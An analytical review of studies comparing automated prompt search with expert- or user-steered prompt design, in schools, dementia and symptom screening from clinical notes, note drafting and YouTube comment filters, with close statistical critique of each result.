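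That advantage didn't carry over to a live test with 359 Dutch high-school students. The teaching scores were almost equal, at 0.565 for the selected prompts and 0.569 for the company's prompt. Students went on to practice exercises after 19.1% of conversations in which the program used its top choice, compared with 19.6% for the company's prompt. The figure was 28.1% when the program sometimes tried other prompts, but this difference was not statistically significant. The automated selection therefore had no clear benefit over one prompt that experts had refined. Because both sides of the comparison used experts' work, the study provides little evidence about what expert input adds to a search.

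Hybrid methods in schools would also depend on how much feedback teachers give on the model's output. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examined 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback that 117 teachers could edit before students saw them. Teachers left about 80% unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any. Some of the unedited feedback was probably good enough already, but an automated prompt search that treated all of it as approved would also learn from comments that nobody had read closely. Most of the corrections would come from a small group of teachers whose preferences might not match their colleagues'.

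## Can unsupervised search be trusted to find symptoms in medical records?

Symptom detection is a hard test for prompt search without human supervision because a missed symptom is harder to notice than a wrong mark, which a student can see and complain about. When a hospital uses a model to screen its records for early signs of dementia, nobody looks again at the patients the model doesn't flag, so a miss can go unnoticed until the disease is more advanced.

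Clinicians can read a record and say whether a symptom is there, which gives the search a definite target. This is one advantage over drafting clinical notes, where Yao, Jaafar and colleagues found in *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?* that experts preferred their own edits after a search. Search alone also did well at finding errors in medical notes, but Myles and colleagues had more than 2,700 notes, far more than most hospitals will have when they want to find one symptom.

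### Expert-refined prompts against five agents

In January 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a direct comparison by Jiazi Tian and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. They tried to identify which of 200 patients had a cognitive concern, such as memory loss or confusion, from more than 3,300 notes. Clinicians had already classified the patients by reviewing their charts. Half of the patients in the development set had a concern, compared with 33% in the test set. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes the lower share as closer to real conditions.

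In one arm of the study, experts looked at the errors each of three language models made and revised the prompt by hand. In the other, five agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, revised the prompt in a reflection loop without the experts. One agent classified the notes, one studied missed cases, one studied false alarms, and two used the findings to write a new prompt.

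HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) gives the F1 scores:

| | Development patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refined by experts | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Prompts refined by agents | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The agents' prompts scored higher than the experts' on the patients the agents had learned from, but lower on new patients. The gap of 0.07 on new patients amounts to only a few people in a test set of this size, so the result doesn't prove that the experts' prompts were better. But a hospital that chose by development score would have picked the agents' prompts.

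The agents also had some human help. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used an older model and six agents. The researchers gave the agents an expert-written guideline for identifying cognitive concerns. In the first round, they gave it to an agent that summarized suggestions, and specificity fell from 0.20 to 0.05. In the second, they gave it to the agent that studied false alarms, and specificity rose to 1.00. No clinician edited the prompt, but someone had to decide which agent should have the guideline.

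### Why sensitivity fell from 91% to 62%

With the agents' prompt, the model found 91% of the affected patients in the development set but only 62% in the test set, where specificity was 98%. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), an account by the research group behind the study, calls this a "prevalence shift".

Prevalence alone can't be the cause. Sensitivity is the share of affected patients the model finds, so adding healthy patients to the test doesn't change it. If the model had still found 91% of affected patients, with 98% specificity, F1 at 33% prevalence would have been about 0.93, the same as on the development set. Either the affected patients differed in some way, or the prompt had overfitted.

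The mix of patients often does change with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity when it is used in a population where the disease is rarer. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. Where a disease is rarer, more of the people who have it tend to be mild cases near that cut-off. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% when researchers compare clear hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population.

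Something similar may have happened in Boston. According to Mass General Brigham, the system struggled when a cognitive concern appeared only in the problem list, with no description in the notes. A test set with more such patients would produce more misses.

The number of notes per patient is a more specific explanation. In the 2025 version, development patients had about 22 notes each and test patients about 11, and one flagged note was enough to classify a patient as affected. A patient with more notes therefore had more chances to be found. Suppose each of an affected patient's notes has the same independent chance of being flagged. If the model misses 9% of affected patients when they have 22 notes, then with 11 notes it would find

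$$1 - \sqrt{0.09} = 0.70$$

Having fewer notes would lower sensitivity from 91% to 70%, even with the same prompt and equally ill patients. It would also reduce false alarms, and specificity did rise slightly from the starting value of about 95% that the development figures imply. This estimate is rough because real notes aren't independent and the averages include healthy patients, but the number of notes could account for most of the drop in sensitivity.

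Overfitting probably explains some of the rest. The change in patients was the same for both sets of prompts, yet F1 fell by 0.19 with the agents' prompts and by only 0.06 with the experts'. This isn't conclusive, because having fewer notes would lower F1 more for a strict prompt that flags few of them.

The scores also depend on how the researchers counted unclear answers. In the 2025 version, they labelled patients "uncertain" if the model gave no usable yes or no, and left them out of the scores. With the agents' final prompt, this removed 33 of the 100 development patients but only 2 of the 100 test patients. Among the patients who remained, sensitivity fell from 84% in the development group to 61% in the test group. If we count affected patients with an uncertain result as missed, it fell from 74% (37 of 50) to 58% (19 of 33). The development score was therefore high partly because it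 left out difficult patients.

To separate these explanations, researchers could run both final prompts on new patients who all have the same number of notes and count every unclear answer as a miss.

### The experts' second look

Some of the model's apparent misses may have been correct decisions. An independent expert reviewed the cases where the model and the original chart review disagreed, without knowing which had made which decision. The expert sided with the model on 7 of its 16 apparent misses and on 58% of all disagreements. The 58% probably includes some patients from the development set, because at 98% specificity the test set has too few false alarms to raise the figure that high.

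If 44% of the missed patients actually had no cognitive concern, sensitivity would be 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.56), or about 74% rather than 62%. About one in four affected patients would still go unflagged.

Even 74% may be too high, because the expert rechecked only the disagreements. If the chart reviewer and the model both missed a patient, nobody checked that patient again, and each such case would lower the true sensitivity. Statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of the problems it causes. Rechecking a random sample of the cases on which the two agreed would have helped.

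The model also had only the notes to work from, while the original reviewers could see complete medical records, as Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes nearly on par with humans* points out. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the model often did not flag a patient whose notes didn't describe memory problems or confusion, even when a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. An expert can reasonably call that a fair reading of the notes, but it is still a failure for a screening program because the patient may need follow-up.

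### Seven rounds of search for rare symptoms

The same research group released its agents as a free program called Pythia and then tested it on other symptoms. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) used 400 notes, one per patient, which removes the problem of unequal numbers of notes. Clinicians had labelled each note for three symptoms: shortness of breath (in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%) and brain fog (3%), the trouble with memory and concentration that some people have after COVID. The study used half the notes for development and half for testing. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, and each search started from only the symptom's name.

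In each round, Pythia measures sensitivity and specificity on the development notes. If one is below its target, the critic for that kind of error explains each mistake, and another agent uses the explanations to rewrite the prompt. If both are too low, Pythia works on sensitivity first. When a new prompt has a lower F1 than the previous one, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and uses the failed one as an example of what to avoid. Cagan and colleagues let this run for seven rounds.

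The search was unstable despite that safeguard. Sensitivity for brain fog on the test notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0, and the model found no cases in rounds 3 and 6. Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle in which an edit to raise specificity made the prompt too strict, and edits to recover sensitivity then made it more unstable.

These failures were barely visible in the accuracy scores, which were between 95% and 97% in the failed rounds. At 3% prevalence, about 6 of the 200 test notes mention brain fog. A prompt that flags nothing classifies the other 194 correctly, for an accuracy of 97%. A prompt that misses all six and wrongly flags four others is still 95% accurate.

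Pythia guides its search by sensitivity, specificity and F1. Sensitivity and F1 both drop to zero when a prompt finds no symptoms, which counts against the suggestion in CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) that chasing high accuracy caused the collapse. High accuracy is more likely to mislead a hospital manager who looks at no other number than to mislead the search.

With only six positive notes, each one changes sensitivity by 17 points, so some of the movement was noise. A prompt that finds 80% of cases in the long run would find all six about 26% of the time and three or fewer about 10% of the time. But it would find none less than once in 10,000 tries, so noise can't explain a swing from 1.0 to 0.0, and the edits must have changed the model's behavior a great deal.

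The table shows F1 on the test notes. The guiding agent was meant to stabilize the search. The word lists contain terms that experts collected for each symptom.

| | Round 1 | Round 7 | With guiding agent | Best round in hindsight | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 (round 2) | 0.058 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 (round 1) | 0.67 |
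| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 (round 6) | 0.79 |

All three symptoms ended with a lower F1 score than after round 1. Cagan and colleagues conclude that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit that pattern, but the final scores fit it only partly. F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, and by 17% for chest pain, which was rarer.

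Pythia's reported 331% improvement over the word list for brain fog is correct, but it is weak evidence of how well Pythia works because the list flagged every note. With six positives in 200 notes, flagging everything gives a precision of 3% and an F1 of 0.058. On the two symptoms where the word list worked, Pythia was slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on the other, which is still respectable for a search that began with one term and no list.

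It's also hard to know what an F1 of 0.25 would mean for patients, because the model could have found one of the six notes with one false alarm, or all six with 36 false alarms. A doctor screening for a serious disease would much prefer finding all six, while a hospital with few staff to follow up might prefer the result with fewer false alarms.

### Redirecting the search or choosing a past round

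Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The guiding agent checked the results after every round. If they hadn't improved, it told the program to switch to a different approach.

Guiding the search reduced the swings on the development notes but made overfitting worse. For brain fog, the guided search reached an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes, the highest of any version, but zero on the test notes. For chest pain, it scored 0.73 on the development notes and 0.64 on the test notes. For shortness of breath, it scored higher on the test notes (0.75) than on the development notes (0.70). The evidence against guidance therefore comes mostly from brain fog, which had six positive notes in each half.

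The other remedy was a selector agent, which chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the development set after all seven rounds had finished. This avoided the collapse, since the agent never returned a prompt that found no symptoms.

The selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so skipping the six later rounds would have given a hospital the same prompts with less computing. The selection rule isn't new, since EvoPrompt and GEPA choose their final prompts in much the same way. The experiment is best read as a warning against returning the last prompt, which PROPEL normally does.

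The rule is also only as reliable as the development score. For brain fog, round 2 would have scored an F1 of 0.44 on the test notes, compared with 0.25 for the round the selector chose. That difference could be a single note, because with one false alarm, one correct flag gives an F1 of 0.25 and two give 0.44. A more serious problem is that a selector that could also choose among the prompts from the guided search would have picked one that had a development F1 of 0.47 but found no cases in the test notes.

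A better selection rule won't solve this without more positive examples. A hospital needs about 60 affected notes to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points. At 3% prevalence, that means labelling about 2,000 notes. Development scores can be useful when positives are plentiful. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), 200 training notes contained 1,287 labelled items, and models ranked in broadly the same order during the search as on 1,000 other notes.

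Hospitals can reduce the labelling by searching for likely positives first. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes a two-stage system in which a small model, with a prompt tuned for high sensitivity, removes text that clearly contains no cognitive concern, and GPT-4o handles the later stage. Clinicians could label the text that remains after a similar first pass. They should also label a random sample of the removed text, or the development set will lack the cases that are hardest for models to classify.

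### Would a clinician have done better?

The experiment supports keeping old prompts and checking each new one before use. A program can do both. For example, a fixed rule could reject any prompt whose sensitivity falls below 80%, which would catch a prompt that finds nothing in the notes used for the check. The results don't show that human approval helps, because a program selected the prompts and no clinician approved them.

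For the same reason, the guiding agent's failure isn't evidence against guidance from doctors. CLAI recommends letting an unstable search finish and then choosing from the results, rather than steering it. The guiding agent had no medical knowledge beyond what was already in the model. A neurologist might know that patients describe brain fog as losing words or rereading the same page, and could add this to the prompt even if none of the six positive notes mentioned it. Nobody has tested whether that would help Pythia.

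Human edits to a prompt can fail just as badly. In the 2025 version of the study, a neurologist reviewed errors and the team revised the prompt four times. One revision added a question about whether a concern was current or only possible. The model then flagged 98 of the 100 development patients and gave no clear answer for the other two, so the team removed the question.

Reading a prompt before approving it may not be enough either. The agents' final prompt in the same study tells the model to answer "yes" if any of several criteria is met. One criterion is "Preserved independence in functional abilities", which describes most healthy people. A doctor who took the prompt literally would expect many false alarms and would probably reject it, but it produced none among the patients with a clear result. A reviewer therefore needs to see test results as well as the text.

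### When search finds a better procedure

A search can raise sensitivity by making the model flag more notes, without making it better at telling affected patients from healthy ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested for this on a related problem. AI scribes draft doctors' notes from consultations and sometimes leave out important details, such as an allergy. A second model can compare the transcript with the note to check for omissions.

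Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and tested whether a model would score the flawed note lower. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight designs, the models were right 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt, voting among several answers, and most GEPA searches changed how many notes the models flagged but did not make them usefully better at finding the incomplete ones.

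One GEPA search did much better. It produced a prompt that tells the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The researchers had independently built a multi-step system that works the same way.

| | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from GEPA | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Researchers' multi-step system | 24.6% | 2.7% |

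This is good evidence for unsupervised search, because the program discovered a procedure that people had also found useful, and its version cost less to run. However, both versions missed more than 60% of the incomplete notes, far too many for a safety check. The researchers' system also names the missing fact and rates its severity, so a doctor can check a flag quickly.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with expert labels. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind. A search that treated those notes as correct would learn to accept the same omissions.

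### Prompts built from psychiatrists' parts

Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026), in *clickBrick prompt engineering*, keep people responsible for every word. Psychiatrists write the parts of a prompt, and software combines them and tests the results. For depression, the parts are:

1. a plain question, asking whether the patient shows symptoms of depression
2. a role, telling the model that it is an experienced psychiatrist
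3. a short definition of depression
4. labelled examples of sentences that do and don't indicate it
5. an instruction to think step by step

This is about the simplest form a hybrid method can take, because the program never writes anything new.

Verhees and colleagues tested unsupervised search on 100 psychiatric admission notes from a German hospital. Three raters, two of them psychiatrists, had labelled each note for 12 kinds of symptom, including anxiety, mania and suicidality. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a prompt that flags nothing scores 50%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best prompt for each symptom averaged 82.8%, compared with 76.4% for the plain question and 56.2% for the worst prompt.

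The paper emphasizes the difference of more than 26 points between the best and worst prompts. The gain of about 6 points over the plain question is more useful, because some of the worst prompts contained typos that the researchers added on purpose. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the best prompt beat the plain question only for depression.

Even the 6 points may be partly luck, because the researchers chose and scored the prompts on the same 100 notes. Suppose a symptom has six equally good prompts, and on 10% of the notes each prompt is right where the plain question is wrong, or the reverse. By the formula that Giummarra and colleagues use, the best prompt would appear to gain about 6 points by chance. That formula overstates the effect for so few prompts, and the 23-point gain for sleep problems is too large to dismiss. But the average improvement on new patients could be much smaller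 than 6 points.

The researchers also used the extracted symptoms to predict each patient's diagnosis at discharge, in a further test on 2,520 admissions. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.9% with the worst Llama prompts to 76.2% with the best. This is encouraging, but the comparison is again with the worst prompts, so it doesn't show whether the best ones beat a plain question.

The testing was useful because the experts couldn't predict which parts would help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best for 7 of the 12 symptoms. For aggression and self-harm, a prompt with three examples did better, and for suicidality no prompt beat the plain question. A more elaborate reasoning prompt that had worked well elsewhere was the worst choice for three symptoms. A psychiatrist who relied on general advice and used one style of prompt for every symptom would have lost accuracy on several.

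Better prompts also can't settle disagreements among the expert raters. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three people, ranged from 0.18 for self-endangerment to 0.73 for suicidality and aggression. The models tended to score higher on symptoms where the raters agreed more.

Verhees and colleagues argue that expert-written prompts are easier to explain than those found by automated search, and they warn that automated search could overfit to a small labelled sample. Their own prompt selection carries a smaller risk of overfitting because they compared only a few prompts. They didn't run an automated search on the same notes, so the study can't show which approach finds more patients.

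### A separate judge for proposed changes

Pythia's agents propose a change and then carry on from it if the score holds up. Newer medical systems put a separate check between a proposal and its adoption. In November 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Improver*, described one for patients with stomach cancer. It predicts how deep the tumor has grown, whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes and how long the patient will survive. The program revises the instructions and workflow but leaves the underlying model unchanged. A round goes like this:

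1. **Propose.** The program writes five plans for a change.
2. **Analyze.** Three separate analyses compare each plan with current errors, with the results of earlier attempts and with the risk of side effects.
3. **Write a contract.** For the chosen plans, the program records what should change, what must stay the same and what result would prove the idea wrong.
4. **Test.** Two candidates run on 20 patients, and the better one runs on the whole development set.
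5. **Judge.** A separate judge compares the new version with the current one under a fixed set of rules and decides which to keep.

Chen and colleagues compared this with three other self-improvement methods. The table shows how AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed for lymph-node prediction. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with affected nodes above one without.

| | Change on 120 development patients | Change on 299 test patients |
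|---|---|---|
| OPRO | +4.6 | −3.3 |
| Penguin-RSI | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| ACE | +3.0 | −1.9 |
| Method with separate judge | +3.5 | +2.6 |

All four methods appeared to improve during development, but three of them made predictions worse for new patients. This is the same problem Tian and Cagan found, in a task where about half of the patients are positive, so rare symptoms aren't the only cause.

Across the three tasks, the method with a judge raised the average test score from 67.4 to 70.3. Most of that gain only brought the agent's workflow up to the level of the underlying model, which scored 69.2 when asked directly, without the workflow. The starting workflow averaged 67.4, 68.5 and 69.4 in different parts of the comparison, which suggests that repeated runs can differ by two points without any search.

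It's also unclear how much the judge contributed. Chen and colleagues removed each of the three analyses in turn and found that each one helped predict survival, but they never removed the judge. The judge is a program, and it can be lenient. For example, it accepted a change that added two X-ray-based images to the model's input, although its own review included the caveat that the gain might come from other changes made at the same time.

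Other designs deal more directly with small numbers of patients. In *Asclepius* (2026), a program rewrites a clinical agent's manual and must base every edit on a failure seen in at least three patients. With six brain fog notes, a pattern of misses would have to appear in half of them to justify an edit.

*MedRSI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a new diagnostic tool only after the tool has kept showing a benefit on later groups of patients. The method improves tools and does not change the prompt, but the same rule would suit a prompt search, because each new group adds positive cases and a prompt that scored well by luck is unlikely to keep doing so.

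MedRSI also gives clinicians a clear role. A model judge rates the harm of each error from 0 to 4 using a written rubric, and clinicians score a sample of cases to check it. The system then decides which errors to work on with the priority

$$q = 1 + \lambda \, \frac{s}{4}$$

where $s$ is the harm rating and $\lambda$ controls how much harm matters. With $\lambda = 2$, a critical error has a priority of 3 and a negligible one has a priority of 1. Four negligible errors therefore still outweigh a critical one, and a hospital that finds this unacceptable can raise $\lambda$.

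None of these systems shows that a clinician must approve every change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, describes a platform that lets a change go live without a person's approval only if the team can undo it and has a reliable way to check it. Otherwise, the platform holds the change and records what is missing. A hospital can restore an old prompt in seconds, so a prompt for a common symptom with hundreds of labelled cases might meet both conditions. The brain fog prompt should not go live without approval, because six positive notes are too few for a reliable check, and restoring the old prompt would not by itself identify the patients the new one had missed.

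## Do people who steer the search gain control or a sense of it?

A doctor who edits a prompt may feel more in control of a model without making it behave any better. Two experiments measured both outcomes after people changed what an automated search had produced. In each, people clearly preferred the version they had helped shape, but it scored about the same as the version from search alone.

### A physician edits the search's prompts

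In 2023, Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draft 14 types of clinical note sections, such as medications and family history, from conversations between doctors and patients. They used five examples of each type to improve the prompt and set aside 1,197 examples in total for testing.

One licensed physician and two people without medical training each rewrote a generic prompt for every section. GPT-4 did the same in a reflection loop. The physician and the lay people then edited the prompts the loop produced. The table gives scores out of 100 for notes written by GPT-4. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a draft shares with a reference note, and medical-concept F1 compares the medical terms in the two.

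| Prompt | ROUGE-1 | Medical-concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 24.99 | 33.13 |
| Written by the physician | 24.06 | 31.84 |
| Written by lay people | 23.87 | 31.88 |
| Search alone | 30.00 | 35.27 |
| Search, then the physician's edits | 28.83 | 35.57 |
| Search, then lay people's edits | 28.28 | 32.68 |

Few experiments compare all three positions on the same task. Search alone did well on these scores, and the physician's own prompt did slightly worse than the generic one. The physician's edits to the searched prompt lowered word overlap by about a point and left the medical content score about the same, while the lay people's edits lowered the medical content score by 2.6 points. Medical training may have kept the physician from deleting something important, but with one physician and two lay people, the difference could also come from the individuals.

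The physician then compared 100 pairs of notes, each with one note from the edited prompt and one from the unedited prompt. The physician preferred the edited prompt's note 75 times and the unedited prompt's note 22 times, with 3 ties. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. But the physician was judging the results of their own edits, and Yao and colleagues don't mention hiding which note came from which prompt. The comparison also shows only that this physician had a consistent preference, not whether another physician would share it.

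### What word overlap rewards

If a draft has $a$ words, the reference has $b$ words, and they share $m$, the ROUGE-1 score is

$$\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Suppose the reference reads "Patient is allergic to penicillin." The correct draft "Penicillin allergy" shares one word with it and scores 2/7, or 29 out of 100. The dangerous draft "Patient is not allergic to penicillin" shares five words and scores 10/11, or 91, about three times as high.

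The search rewarded copying the style of the reference notes. In each round, GPT-4 received a draft and the reference and was prompted to explain why the current prompt hadn't produced the reference. According to Yao and colleagues, the searched prompts tended to require fixed forms, such as writing "None" when there was nothing to report. If the reference is "None", a draft that says "None" scores 100 and one that says "No known allergies" scores 0, although both are correct.

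The results for individual sections fit this account. ROUGE-1 rose by 24.7 points for medications and 14.2 for allergies. The gains for the diagnosis and the chief complaint were 22.1 and 8.9 points, though two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which section had which gain. These four sections, often no more than a list or a phrase, account for nearly all of the search's advantage over the generic prompt. The other ten showed no change on average, and the score for the general history, one of the most common sections, fell by 4 points. The overall score counts every section equally, and weighting the sections by their number of notes would reduce the gain from 5 points to about 2.

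Yao and colleagues suggest that the physician's edits lowered ROUGE-1 because they removed stock entries like "None". That may explain part of the drop. But the scores for medications and allergies, where "None" should matter most, hardly changed after the edits, while the score for family and social history fell from 30.5 to 24.2. Medical-concept F1 depends less on format, but a list of concepts that includes "allergic" and "penicillin" doesn't show whether the patient can take the drug. Neither score is enough to determine whether the physician's edits improved the notes.

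### Sixteen people steer a comment filter

Wang and colleagues ran a closer comparison with Promptimizer, which groups a filter's mistakes and lets the user choose how to correct them. Sixteen students each built a filter for YouTube comments, either to catch political hate speech or to find comments rich in knowledge about food and culture. The starting descriptions were deliberately vague, so the students had to work out what they wanted. They labelled 20 comments for building the filter, 80 for finding its mistakes and 100 for testing it.

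The comparison method was ProTeGi, adapted to use the same classifier and a similar search budget. Both methods refined the same starting filter for three rounds. The participant steered one method, while ProTeGi used only the labels.

| On the 100 test comments | Steered by the participant | ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.638 | 0.630 |
| Precision | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| Sensitivity | 0.599 | 0.598 |
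| F1 | 0.756 | 0.749 |

The automated rounds improved on the starting filter's accuracy of 0.570 by 6.0 percentage points, and the steered rounds improved on it by 6.8. All 16 participants still preferred steering, though they found it mentally demanding. They rated the steered changes as easier to understand and more effective.

The F1 scores can't be right as they stand. A participant's F1 is never higher than the average of that participant's precision and sensitivity, so the mean F1 for the steered filters can't be above 0.658. At least one of the rows must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The accuracy scores are also nearly tied, so the main result doesn't depend on F1.

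It's also uncertain whether steering made the changes clearer. In the example Wang and colleagues print, ProTeGi produced a block of text that had grown mainly by adding examples, and one participant complained about this. An automated search confined to Promptimizer's separate lists of rules might have been just as easy to follow.

However, participants saw no difference in clarity between the starting filters, which the two methods had built without steering. Wang and colleagues think those prompts were still simple enough to understand in any format. Alternatively, people may find a change easier to understand when they asked for it.

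### Why the preference is clearer than the tie

If each participant had picked a method at random, the chance of all 16 choosing steering would have been 1 in 65,536. With 95% confidence, at least 79% of similar users would prefer steering under the same conditions.

The accuracy result is much less certain. A difference of 0.8 points is less than one comment per participant. Suppose that on 20% of the comments one filter is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference for one participant is then

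$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{100}} = 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. Averaging over 16 participants reduces it to about 1.1 points. The true effect of steering could then lie anywhere from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 3.0, and differences between participants would widen that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, the researchers would need about 16,000 labelled comments, or 1,000 from each participant.

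Wang and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as comparable, which is fair if they mean that they found no difference, but that doesn't show the methods are equally accurate. A gap of one or two points would matter little for sorting YouTube comments, but in a hospital that screens 10,000 patients, each point represents 100 people.

### Three weeks with YouTube creators

Wang and colleagues then gave their tool Puffin to ten YouTube creators, whose channels had from fewer than 500 to more than a million subscribers. Over three weeks, the creators made 41 filters, 23 to deal with unwanted comments and 18 to find comments worth reading. Six of the ten wanted to keep using the tool or were already doing so.

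These numbers are encouraging but easy to overrate, because each creator was asked to make at least one new filter a week, which accounts for about 30 of the 41. The study included no rival method and no accuracy test on labelled comments. The deployment shows that people outside a laboratory can steer a search, but not that steering gives them better filters.

One creator preferred the easiest method for collecting questions from viewers but wanted precision when a filter would remove comments. Another found, while labelling examples, that their preferences were less clear than they had thought. Steering couldn't fix a filter for comments unrelated to a video, which worked badly because the model had no information about the video.

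*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of people's views on system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots, found a similar wish for limited control. While 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over these prompts, only 8.3% wanted to edit them without restriction. One participant feared not knowing how their changes would affect output quality. That fear is reasonable, and letting people edit the prompts does not by itself address it.

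### Unmeasured wishes or pride in one's own work

One explanation for the preferences is that people gained something the scores didn't measure. One participant in the Promptimizer experiment cared more about catching racist and xenophobic comments than merely mean ones. Another would rather catch too many comments than too few. A filter can better match such priorities with no change in accuracy. Likewise, the physician may have removed clutter that made the notes tiresome to read.

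The other explanation is that people like what they have helped make. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast how 20 students had ranked on a math test, with the option of using a statistical model. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that having some control mattered more than how much.

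Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and relied on the model more, which made their own forecasts more accurate. Letting doctors edit a searched prompt may likewise make them more willing to use the model. This could be a good reason for a hospital to allow edits even if they don't improve the prompt, as long as they do no harm.

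Later research gives reasons to doubt that a feeling of control explains everything. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran an experiment in which 762 people browsed a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that supposedly changed how popular the posts were but actually shuffled them at random. This fake control raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than an earlier study had reported, and only among people who used it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome.

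Moving a slider is not much like spending an hour refining a filter, though. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), which is a closer comparison, people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the text the AI produced. Editing 14 prompts for clinical notes probably has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that effort, or a few memorable examples, may have biased their participants' ratings.

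Both explanations are probably partly true, and how much that matters depends on the use. The owner of a personal comment filter decides what counts as a good result, so the owner's preference is direct evidence that the filter works. A clinical note also has to serve the patient and the next doctor who reads it, so its editor's preference is much weaker evidence that the note is good.

### Criteria that change as people see outputs

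People may not know what they want before they start steering, though tests of steering are often designed as if they do. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers design checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could discover those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

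The drift took two forms, and five of the nine developers showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. A search that learned from those two grades would follow a standard its user had already abandoned.

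The criteria might not settle even with more time. Shankar and colleagues point out that the criteria depend partly on the outputs, so a new prompt or model can change them again.

Their separate test of criteria chosen by people gave mixed results. For product descriptions, checks based on human choices caught 73% of the bad outputs and a fully automated system caught 49%, at the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both caught 33%. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and two of them graded the outputs, so this test has the same weakness as the physician's 100 comparisons.

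Experts in medicine and education change their criteria too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), five dietitians and five math teachers wrote criteria for a model's answers before and after reading three of them. The number of criteria stayed about the same, but the kinds changed. The dietitians' average number of criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand rose from 0 to 4.2, while the number about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

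Some of these changes were clearly useful. One dietitian ruled out two diets only after a model had recommended them. But lay users, experts and language models also began writing criteria for features that the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. An expert who stops requiring follow-up questions because no answer included them has lowered the standard to fit the model. The study leaves open whether people are learning from the outputs or overfitting to them.

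A change of mind can reverse the result of a comparison like the Promptimizer experiment, where participants labelled the test comments before they steered. Suppose a participant later changes their mind about 10 of the 100 comments, and the two filters do equally well on the other 90:

| Labels used for the 10 comments | Steered filter right | Automatic filter right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 7 |
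| Revised | 8 | 3 |

The automatic filter leads by five points on the old labels and trails by five on the new ones. At least one participant revised some labels while steering. Relabelling the test comments afterwards would help, but by then people may have adopted the standards of the filter they worked on. Researchers should report the results with both sets of labels.

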